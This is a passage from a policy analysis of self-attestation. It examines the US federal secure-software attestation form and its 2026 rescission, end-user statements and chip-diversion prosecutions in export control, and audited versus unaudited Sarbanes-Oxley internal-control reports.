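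| It makes "a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source code supply chains" | Evidence of bad faith, or of no real effort |
| It has "a policy or process to address discovered security vulnerabilities" before release | Evidence that it has neither |
| It scanned version 4.2 on June 3, 2024, found 31 serious vulnerabilities and fixed 29 before release | A scan report with a different date or different numbers |

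The company cannot honestly fill in the numbers in the claim about version 4.2 without running a scan. Only the word "serious" is open to interpretation, and the scan report shows what the company knew. The claim may also affect conduct directly, because a company that has to tell its customer about two unfixed vulnerabilities has a reason to fix them first.

By contrast, a company could truthfully attest that it has a policy on vulnerabilities and still sell software full of them. President Biden's second cybersecurity order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025), described a similar problem, noting that some suppliers commit to good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". It did not say how many suppliers did this, or whether any had signed the form. Participants in the July 2025 meeting made the same point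 by saying that someone can have a clean kitchen and still make dangerous food.

The loose wording is understandable, because the same form had to suit a ten-person company and a global cloud provider, and a rigid rule might require pointless work from one of them. However, at an earlier meeting of 14 people from ten agencies, held under the same anonymity rule, participants said they struggled with self-attestation partly because NIST's underlying framework offers guidelines rather than concrete requirements, with no checklist to follow (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2024-08*).

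Precise claims can also mislead, because a company could use a weak scanner that finds three vulnerabilities instead of 31. The form would need to specify the tool and how to run it. Detailed records could also help attackers. One participant in the 2024 meeting warned that an inventory of a single program's components is not a useful target for a foreign government, but a collection covering all civilian systems could be. A file of unfixed vulnerabilities would be even more useful to attackers. An agency could reduce this risk by collecting only the date and the totals, and requiring the company to keep the full report for a later inspection.

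### From mandate to option

M-22-18 originally gave agencies 270 days, until June 11, 2023, to collect attestations for critical software, a category that NIST defined. On June 9, Young postponed the deadline. CISA had published only a draft of the form by then. The new deadlines gave agencies three months after OMB approved the final form to collect attestations for critical software, and six months for other software.

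CISA received 110 sets of public comments on the form, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). OMB apparently approved the form on March 8, 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software Developments* (2024), and CISA published it three days later. CISA then opened an online repository for completed forms, which it announced in *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). Commerce's collection procedures took effect on June 8.

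The government never finished the regulation that would have written the attestation requirement into standard federal contracts, so Higgins and Bradley gave contracting officers a template letter for requesting the form. A suit under the False Claims Act must show that a false form mattered to payment, and standard contract terms would probably have made that easier.

Nobody was checking the forms centrally either. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that agencies were expected to review attestations themselves and that the public could not see the results. President Biden's order of January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, would have changed this. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence. CISA would have checked that every form was complete and continuously validated a sample of them. The National Cyber Director,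 a White House official, would have published the results by company and product version, and the order encouraged the Director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

This plan would have added most of what the form lacked. Random sampling would have exposed every signer to some chance of a check, and publication would have let other customers react. The plan's main weakness was that CISA would have relied on summaries the companies wrote themselves. A company willing to sign a false form might also write a false summary, though it would have to invent more details and involve more people.

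The checks were cancelled before they could start. Under the order's timetable, the new contract rules were not due until about mid-June 2025, and CISA then had another 30 days to set up its program. In June, President Trump's executive order *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* deleted the whole subsection. The basic duty to collect attestations survived because it came from the 2021 order and OMB's memos. It remained in force until January 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

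OMB then rescinded both of Young's memos in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), memo M-26-05, dated January 23. Vought, OMB's director under Trump, wrote that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it had diverted agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still inventory their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may continue to use the form but no longer have to.

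Vought cited no evaluation of the form. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued with Trump's June order, had already used the phrase "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" about the requirements in Biden's January order, most of which had not yet taken effect. Vought applied the same phrase to a form that agencies had been collecting for 19 months. The form was unproven only in the sense that no one had tested whether it worked, so its withdrawal is not evidence that it failed.

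Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official in the Biden White House, defended the old policy in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*. He argued that the government had been using its purchasing power to improve software for the whole economy, and that the new memo offered no replacement. He disputed that the form was burdensome, citing the estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes. He predicted that separate forms for each agency would create more work than one common form.

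The time estimate is weak support for Leiserson's case, partly because DHS had borrowed most of it. Few companies can have examined their practices closely if the form took only an afternoon. If it took far longer because companies were finding and fixing problems, the burden was partly a sign that the form was working. His point about separate forms is stronger. A supplier to ten agencies could sign the common form once and send it to all of them, but it may now face ten sets of questions.

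### Whether anything changed

No published evaluation of the form's effect on security appears to exist, and CISA does not appear to have published how many companies filed. CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, a catalog entry for the database of completed forms, lists the database as non-public. Even with access, the database would undercount filings, because participants in the August 2024 meeting said some agencies were collecting information but not uploading it.

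The government planned to count the companies that could not sign. Young's 2023 memo committed OMB to start collecting, within a year, figures on remediation plans, extensions, waivers, and products that did not meet the minimum requirements. These figures would help show whether companies felt able to admit gaps. If thousands signed and almost none filed a plan, for example, we might suspect many had interpreted the practices generously. Vought's memo did not mention any such figures.

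A commentary published by Federal News Network argued that OMB should not let CISA judge success by the number of forms submitted. It proposed counting how many government requests for bids asked for specific data on where a product's code came from. This count would measure whether agencies were asking for evidence, but not whether the software had improved.

Court cases are not yet a useful guide. The cybersecurity settlements in the previous section concerned other duties or conduct that predated the form. Any whistleblower suit filed in 2025 over a false attestation could still be under seal.

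Only 20% of affected businesses were ready just before the first deadline, according to a survey reported in Industry Today's *CISA’s Software Development Attestation Form* (2024). Federal Times (2024) reported on what appears to be the same survey under a headline predicting that many software makers would miss the deadline. The survey covered just over 100 security professionals, so even if they were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. The survey also doesn't show what the other 80% did next.

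The two meetings of agency staff give some idea of how suppliers responded. In 2024, participants reported that some companies supplying software to government contractors had resisted attesting or asked for extra payment to do it. One participant said that other companies were making their projects open-source to avoid having to attest. This is an unusual way to avoid attesting because it lets outsiders examine the software directly, and the group welcomed it for that reason.

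Participants in 2024 also wondered which agency had the resources to enforce the policy, as the Internal Revenue Service does for taxes. One called self-attestation a sound concept with poor execution. Participants in 2025 called the form flexible, since chief executives attested only to the best of their ability, and noted that agencies could have the requirement waived. They said agencies had resorted to using their own resources to verify the security of their software supply chains.

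These remarks come from two meetings with 26 places in total, filled by people with a particular interest in software security, so they cannot show how common any of these responses were. The passages on attestation do not mention a company that improved its security because of the form, but the meetings were not designed to find one. GAO's review of how agencies had implemented the 2021 order took place before they began collecting the forms.

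Researchers with access to the repository could still learn something from the staggered deadlines. Producers of critical software had to attest by June 2024 and other producers by September. If the form improved security, producers of critical software might have started fixing known vulnerabilities faster that summer, before the others did. The comparison would be rough, because three months is a short time and a company selling both kinds of software could sign once for all its products. Vought's memo also lets researchers compare agencies that keep the form with agencies that drop it. But the agencies that keep it probably care more about software security to begin with, and may already choose better suppliers.

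## End-user statements in export control, where some signers mean to deceive

The executives and suppliers in the preceding regimes mostly ran real businesses, and some of their false statements may have come from carelessness. In export control, some buyers lie from the start. Someone who plans to send AI chips to China illegally must convince a seller that the chips are going elsewhere, and a signed statement helps.

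### What the buyer signs and who relies on it

An end-user statement is a buyer's signed declaration of who will use controlled goods, where and for what. Goods are controlled if the government requires a license to send them to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for commercial goods with military uses and decides on license applications. Officials call it diversion when goods go to a user or place other than the one the buyer declared.

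The statement can be very short. A buyer might certify that a set of servers is not destined for China, or that a named company in Thailand is the end user. The seller relies on it to decide whether the sale needs a license, and the maker of a component, such as the chips inside a server, may rely on it too. The government sees the statement only if someone applies for a license or an investigation begins.

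Until November 2026, a seller generally needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to China but not to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore. The buyer's statement about the destination therefore often determined whether the government examined the sale.

The penalties in the earlier arithmetic also do little to deter this kind of signer. The signer may live abroad, beyond the reach of US courts, and the company named on the form may own nothing a court could take. Someone who set up the company to smuggle chips is also unlikely to be very reluctant to sign a false statement. US law therefore puts much of the burden on the seller, which has assets and a business to lose.

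### Knowledge and red flags

Many export rules apply only if the seller knows that the goods are going to a forbidden user or use. The knowledge standard exists to prevent sellers from staying ignorant by filing the buyer's statement and asking nothing further. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the regulations count awareness of a high probability that this is so as knowledge, and allow the Bureau to infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of the facts.

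"Red flags" are facts that should make a seller doubt the buyer's account. The Bureau's guidance for exporters gives examples such as a customer who is reluctant to say how it will use the product, or whose business has no need for it. A seller who notices a red flag has to look into it and should not go ahead without a satisfactory explanation or a license. A December 2024 rule added eight red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

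Under the same guidance, an exporter who sees no red flags generally has no duty to verify what the customer says, and an exporter who collects little information will see few red flags. The Bureau warns exporters not to avoid bad news, but it is hard to prove that someone avoided a fact they never came across.

Sellers can face large penalties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One $95 million penalty, against the design-software company Cadence, made up 88% of the administrative part of the 2025 total. In February 2026 the Bureau imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Both companies had exported to organizations on the Entity List, the Bureau's public list of restricted parties. The penalties are therefore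 weak evidence of the risk to a seller that accepts a false statement from a buyer that is not on the list.

### Three chip cases

Two signed certifications failed to secure a sale in the case of Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a license for export to China. According to the prosecutors, English certified that the servers were not destined for China or any other country subject to heightened export requirements, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million of the price.

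The seller kept asking questions after it had the certification. When English wanted Zheng and Kelly included in emails about its compliance review, the seller replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list of recipients. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the purchase was never completed. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and signed a certification that it was the end user. That sale also failed, though the Justice Department does not say why.

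The certifications may still help the prosecution. As in Nitin Shah's case, prosecutors need evidence of what the signer intended, and here they have text messages. In one, Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China. In another, he wrote that if they only talked about it, "no one can hold it as evidence" against them. Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, and the other two men surrendered three days later. As of that month, they had not stood trial on the charges, and the law presumes them innocent.

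The second case was far larger, and people working for the seller allegedly took part. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment, as summarized in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 under records that falsely showed it as the end user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

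Prosecutors allege that Liaw, Chang and Sun worked with executives of the buyer to prepare the false records for Super Micro's own staff, who had to approve the sales. The knowledge standard works best when a company wants to find out whom it is selling to, and less well when its sales executives already know and are hiding this from their compliance department.

Super Micro also audited the buyer's purchases in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for the inspectors to find. They later staged some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for that visit, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who counted boxes and compared serial numbers might have found nothing wrong. Switching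 on a few randomly chosen servers would have been a harder test to fake.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to start on November 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea. Super Micro was not a defendant and denied knowing about the scheme. Sun's plea supports the allegations about his own conduct but does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

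In the third case, the buyer, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips over about seven months. Covering Katy News, a local outlet, citing court documents, reports that Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the products must stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. He then sent chips through Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, with papers that misdescribed them. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

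Hsu's written acknowledgment did not stop him, but it is good evidence that he knew the rules. It contained no claim about the end user that anyone could have tested. A seller would have learned more from facts about his company. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it started buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite. A U.S. attorney quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". A visit to its office could have alerted a seller that an order from such a company for tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips was suspicious.

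### How much a signature tells the seller

These three cases suggest that people who plan to divert chips are willing to sign end-user statements, though they can't show how many such statements are false. A calculation with invented figures shows how little a signature then helps to tell honest buyers from diverters.

Suppose 5% of buyers are diverters. When a seller asks for an end-user statement, 95% of the diverters sign, and so do 98% of the honest buyers. The remaining honest buyers refuse, perhaps because their lawyers object to the wording. Alternatively, the seller could send someone to examine each buyer. Let 30% of diverters and 98% of honest buyers pass that check. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a buyer who passes either test is a diverter:

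odds after = odds before × (share of diverters who pass ÷ share of honest buyers who pass)

For the signature, the fraction on the right is 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, so the odds hardly move. For the check it is 0.30 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.31. With 10,000 buyers, the results are as follows:

| Test | Diverters who pass | Honest buyers who pass | Chance that a buyer who passes is a diverter | Chance that a buyer who fails is a diverter |
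|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% | – |
| Signature | 475 | 9,310 | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| Check | 150 | 9,310 | 1.6% | 64.8% |

The signature lowers the seller's chance of facing a diverter from 5% to 4.9%, while the check lowers it to 1.6%. Together they lower it to 1.5%, assuming that passing one doesn't change a buyer's chance of passing the other. A seller who already checks buyers therefore learns almost nothing more from the signature.

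A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature, because it raises the chance that the buyer is a diverter from 5% to nearly 12%. Most buyers who refuse are still honest, so a seller who turned them all away would lose 190 honest customers to avoid 25 diverters. Turning away buyers who fail the check would lose the same number of honest customers but avoid 350 diverters.

The example assumes that every buyer orders the same amount. If diverters order ten times as much as honest buyers, they receive about a third of the goods when the seller relies on signatures, and about 14% when it checks. The Super Micro allegations make this a serious concern because they describe one buyer spending $2.5 billion.

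Having to sign may also deter some diverters, who would rather not create evidence against themselves. If only 80% of diverters were willing to sign, the chance that a signer was a diverter would be 4.1%. That is an improvement, but the check still does much better.

The statement can also give the seller a named end user to investigate, which the calculation leaves out. In the Zheng case, the chip maker could try to verify the buyer because the order named a particular Thai company.

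### End-use checks

The government makes its own visits, called end-use checks, to confirm what buyers have declared. The Bureau reports completing 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 were pre-license checks, which take place before the Bureau decides on a license. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which take place after the goods have left.

The Bureau also processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license visit for every 565 applications. In the invented example, if officials visited one buyer in 565 at random, the chance that an approved buyer was a diverter would stay at almost exactly 5%. In practice, officials try to choose risky buyers to visit, and they also review applications in other ways.

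A visit after shipment comes too late to keep the goods from a diverter, but it can stop the next sale and give investigators a lead. The prospect of a visit may also deter some buyers. The audits in Telle's Norwegian study improved companies' later compliance, but those companies had plants they meant to keep running. A shell company can close after one large delivery, and its owner can order again under a new name.

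The best breakdown of results concerns checks related to Russia and Belarus. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) gives the ratings for 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is complying with the license and the export rules | 544 | 80% |
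| Unfavorable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company would not cooperate or could not be found | 94 | 14% |

The share of unfavorable results was 1% in 2022 and 7% in 2023. Neither figure estimates how often buyers lie. The rate of lying among the buyers visited could be higher, because some unverified buyers were probably diverters and a buyer can get a favorable rating by staging a warehouse. The rate among all buyers could be lower, because the Bureau's specialists were looking for suspicious shipments.

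The inspector general found that most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or did not use the Bureau's main guidelines for choosing targets, and their searches were inconsistent. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment.

The State Department's separate program for weapons and other defense goods, Blue Lantern, reports a much higher share of unfavorable results. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the share was more than one third in fiscal year 2024 (*Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*) and less than one third in 2025 (*Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*). The two agencies check different goods and choose their targets separately, so the gap does not show that arms buyers lie more often. The small improvement could reflect a change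 in whom the State Department chose to visit.

Checks in China have been rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against about 9.35 million exports, or about one for every 14,600. The export total, however, appears to include ordinary goods that need no inspection.

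The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks the Bureau had chosen to make had stayed open for months or years, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. Among the other 76, specialists had failed to open a preliminary investigation in five cases that called for one because of the delays. In 13 cases they had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list that the Bureau uses to screen future licenses. Managers learned of the overdue checks only through the audit. The Bureau agreed to improve its monitoring.

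Punishment takes even longer. The Bureau opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years covered by the earlier audit, and had closed only seven when the auditors checked. According to the auditors, a case generally takes four to five years. A penalty that distant does little to deter a diverter who gives little weight to the future, though warning other sellers sooner could still prevent further sales.

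Better data may come from a new law that requires the Bureau to report to congressional committees every year on its end-use checks and on certain license applications (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

### Certifications for chip exports to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exporting some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. It had presumed that it would deny licenses for these chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case if the exporter provides a list of additional certifications, and otherwise still presumes denial.

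The certifications differ in who knows the facts and who has to check them:

| Subject of the certification | Who knows the facts | Outside check required before export |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's technical performance | The exporter | Test by an independent US laboratory |
| Enough supply for US customers, and exports to China and Macau within a set limit | The exporter | None |
| No military or other prohibited users | Mainly the customer in China | None |
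| The customer's remote users, screening procedures and building security | Mainly the customer in China | None |

An exporter may export at most half as much total processing power as it has shipped to US customers in the same product. The laboratory can test a sample of each batch and must have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. This verification is strong, but it covers only the chip's performance, which the exporter knows well and anyone with the right equipment can measure. Nobody outside the deal has to confirm who will use the chip, which is what a diverter would lie about.

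In the rule, the Bureau does promise to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It does not specify which elements are relevant, how often it will check, or whether it will do so before the chips leave. Given the Bureau's record with post-shipment checks in China, an exporter might reasonably doubt how routine the confirmations will be. The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, adding 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. At about 17 minutes per application, that is hardly enough time to investigate a customer's users and security.

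On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released data on exporters' applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The data covered December 2025 to May 11, 2026. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article from a conservative news site, quotes the committee as saying that exporters rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every Nvidia and AMD application. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

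If every applicant gives the same answer, it cannot help an official tell risky sales from safe ones. In the formula, diverters and honest buyers both pass 100% of the time, so the odds do not change. The Bureau approved only 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, so it evidently relied on something other than that answer. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for.

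None of this proves that the ratings were false. The companies may have applied only for customers they trusted, and according to RedState, the records showed that none of the approved chips had yet shipped. A low risk of diversion also means only that the chips will probably stay with the declared customer, whether or not that customer is safe. Tencent was already on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies when Commerce approved its chips, but chips that stayed with Tencent would not have been diverted. The committee's stronger complaint is about the possible smuggling fronts. If it is right, the exporter's uniform rating concealed the risk of diversion that the question was meant to reveal.

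### When silence counts as knowledge

A company in China can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to restrict this. It took effect on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that rents more than 12 million units of processing power, as the Bureau measures it, to companies based in China or certain other countries. The most powerful chips that qualify under the January rule have just under 21,000 units each, so about 570 of them would reach the limit.

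The rule also narrows the gap in the older guidance. A seller must now ask a foreign data center how it screens its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data center refuses or cannot give enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that creates this presumption unless the seller resolves it.

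Before this change, a seller with no information could often go ahead because it had seen no red flags. Missing information is now a reason to apply for a license, so a seller gains less by not asking. No such presumption applied to ILC Astrospace's missing security score.

The presumption has two weaknesses, however. It applies only when a data center gives no answer, so an operator can avoid it by inventing a list of harmless customers. It also gives a dishonest operator that might have stayed silent a stronger reason to lie. The seller must still respond to red flags in the answer, but it may not find any if the lie is convincing.

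The other weakness is that the presumption harms honest data centers that can't answer, perhaps because they have promised their customers confidentiality. In the invented example, nearly nine out of ten buyers who refused to sign were honest. Since the presumption leads to a license application rather than a ban, such a data center could still explain itself to the Bureau. The mistake then does less harm, provided that officials examine the application properly and quickly.

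An honest data center may also not know enough to make an accurate statement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule reaches beyond the data center's direct customers and can apply if a permitted customer uses the rented chips to train an AI model for a Chinese company. The data center would have to ask its customer, then either believe the answer or find a way to check it. Each additional party in the chain could make a false statement, and puts the exporter further from the person who knows how the chips are used.

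WilmerHale also questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for these measures. The Bureau had advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported a bill to expand its powers, which Congress has not passed. If a court struck down the control on remote access, the presumption would end too.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer says about their use. This covers the Thai buyers named in the Zheng case and the countries through which Hsu sent his chips. A false end user in Thailand no longer keeps a sale from the Bureau's review, but it could still mislead the officials who read the application. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports. A shell company like Hao Global,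 which was based in Texas, might try to use that exemption.

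## What outside checks find that self-assessments leave out

The government's check of LOGZONE's security score covered one company. Larger comparisons exist for three kinds of claims: managers' reports on their companies' internal controls, taxpayers' reports of their income, and chemical companies' reports on their environmental progress. Independent parties checked only some of the managers' and taxpayers' claims. No outsider had to check the chemical companies' reports, but researchers could compare these companies' pollution with that of companies that had made no commitment.

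### Internal controls with and without an auditor

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls every year. They must report any material weakness, which is a flaw serious enough to let a material error into the accounts. Section 404(b) adds an independent auditor's opinion.

Smaller companies need only the managers' assessment. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains that in July 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million in public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, from the auditor's opinion. The SEC extended the exemption in 2020 to most companies with annual revenue below $100 million, according to McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*.

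Self-assessment uncovers some problems. When small companies first had to assess their own controls, they disclosed material weaknesses at a substantially higher rate. But where auditors also examine the controls, the auditors detect most of the weaknesses. Managers may have less reason to look, and some companies have too few trained accountants to assess their controls well. In Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, which covers reports for 2021, 71.5% of the managers' assessments that found controls ineffective cited a lack of trained accounting staff, compared with 48.7% of the auditors'.

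Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what companies and investors gained and lost when small companies did without the auditor's opinion. According to Free Writings (2018), a law blog, they measured the gain by comparing how much audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014. General increases in audit prices should have affected both groups, so the extra increase at non-exempt companies approximates the cost of the auditor's opinion. On this basis, exempt companies saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014.

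The losses came from companies that had ineffective controls but reported them as effective. Ge and colleagues estimate that these companies' operating performance was $719 million lower because they did not fix the problems. Their market value also fell by $935 million, later than it would have if they had disclosed the weaknesses.

Adding the two losses together would be misleading, because much of the $935 million is a transfer between shareholders. While a company hides a weakness, investors who buy its shares pay too much, but those who sell gain. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it is almost twice the fees saved. However, the fees understate the savings, because companies also spend staff time on testing and documenting controls. An auditor might also have missed some of the weaknesses that managers failed to report, in which case the exemption did not cause all of the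 loss.

### What the auditors missed

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. Only 32.4% of them had disclosed a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original accounts. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

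These reports had to include an auditor's opinion, so the result is a reason for caution about audits as much as about self-assessments. The share of companies reporting their weaknesses also fell over time, so a decline in reported weaknesses doesn't necessarily mean that controls improved.

Incentives seem to have mattered. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise outside capital or paid their auditor large fees for other work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor put in more effort, or if the auditor or managers had recently changed. An auditor who earns consulting fees from a company could lose them by embarrassing it, and a new auditor has no earlier favorable opinion to defend. These are associations, however, and a company with obvious problems may both replace its auditor and need more audit work.

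The 32.4% figure probably overstates how much audits miss, because a study of restatements leaves out the companies that fixed their weaknesses in time. Suppose 1,000 companies have a material weakness, and 600 of them report it. Reporting leads most of them to fix the problem, so only 5% later restate their accounts, compared with 15% of the 400 that don't report. A researcher who studies the restatements will find 30 companies that reported their weakness and 60 that did not. The reporting rate will appear to be 33%, when it is actually 60%. The bias could run the other way if reporting a weakness attracts scrutiny that uncovers more errors. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses do not lead to restatements.

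A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu had a similar result. As Global Compliance News reports, they examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 14, 2004, when the section 404 reports became mandatory, and the end of 2010. Before announcing the restatement, 134 had reported a material weakness. Of the other 525, 314 disclosed one afterward. Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 30% did so in time to warn investors.

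According to the American Accounting Association, Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that restated their accounts were more likely to be penalized if they had already reported weaknesses in their controls. This was true even when there was evidence that the misstatement was intentional. The companies that reported weaknesses may have had more serious problems, which would explain some of the difference. But an earlier admission also helps prove that managers knew about a problem, as the consultant's report did in MORSECORP's case. If penalties fall mainly on companies that admit weaknesses, managers have a reason to call their controls effective and hope the auditor agrees.

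Two other studies give some idea of how reliable auditors' opinions are. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes one that followed 14,000 auditors' opinions on large and midsized companies for three years. Auditors had reported material weaknesses before almost 30% of the frauds that came to light, which gave investors some warning, but about 70% of the frauds followed a clean opinion. Most of the weaknesses reflected accounting errors, and only a few preceded a fraud. The other study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, examines 56 companies whose managers and auditors missed material weaknesses in their first section 404 reviews and later had to amend their reports.

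### The cost for small companies

Larger companies spend more on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley, but smaller ones spend more in proportion to their size, according to GAO. This is partly because some audit work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one. Regulators revised the auditing standard to let auditors do less at simpler companies, but Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that smaller companies still paid proportionately more under the revised standard. They note that this does not prove the audits cost more than they are worth.

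Some small companies may have left the stock market to avoid the costs. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, reviewed research on compliance costs, share prices and companies' exits from public markets, and found qualified support for the view that the Act had several negative effects on small companies, at least at first. Much of the early expense went into setting up procedures. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of the audit requirement argued that costs would fall once companies only had to maintain those procedures, and that auditors would get better at finding weaknesses.

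Even with the exemption in place, investors could know which companies had an outside auditor check their internal controls. GAO recommended in 2013 that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose this. Investors could then discount an unaudited report, and a small company with good controls could choose to pay for an audit to distinguish itself.

### Whether an audit protects the chief executive

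An outside check could also make executives less accountable, if directors and investors treat it as proof that the company did what it should. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2022), in *The Certification Effect of New Legislation*, tested this by looking at which companies replaced their chief executive within a year of announcing a restatement. They compared companies just below the $75 million threshold, which were then temporarily exempt from section 404, with companies between $75 million and $150 million.

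| | Before Sarbanes-Oxley | After Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies that replaced their chief executive | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Covered companies that replaced their chief executive | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

Pozner and colleagues argue that investors saw the covered companies as legitimate, despite errors in their accounts, because the law held them to a stricter standard. Exempt companies lacked this protection and had to show in some other way that they took the problem seriously. Dismissing the chief executive is a very visible way to do that. Finance chiefs are more directly responsible for the accounts, but the rate at which companies replaced them did not change in either group. This supports the view that the dismissals of chief executives were partly for show.

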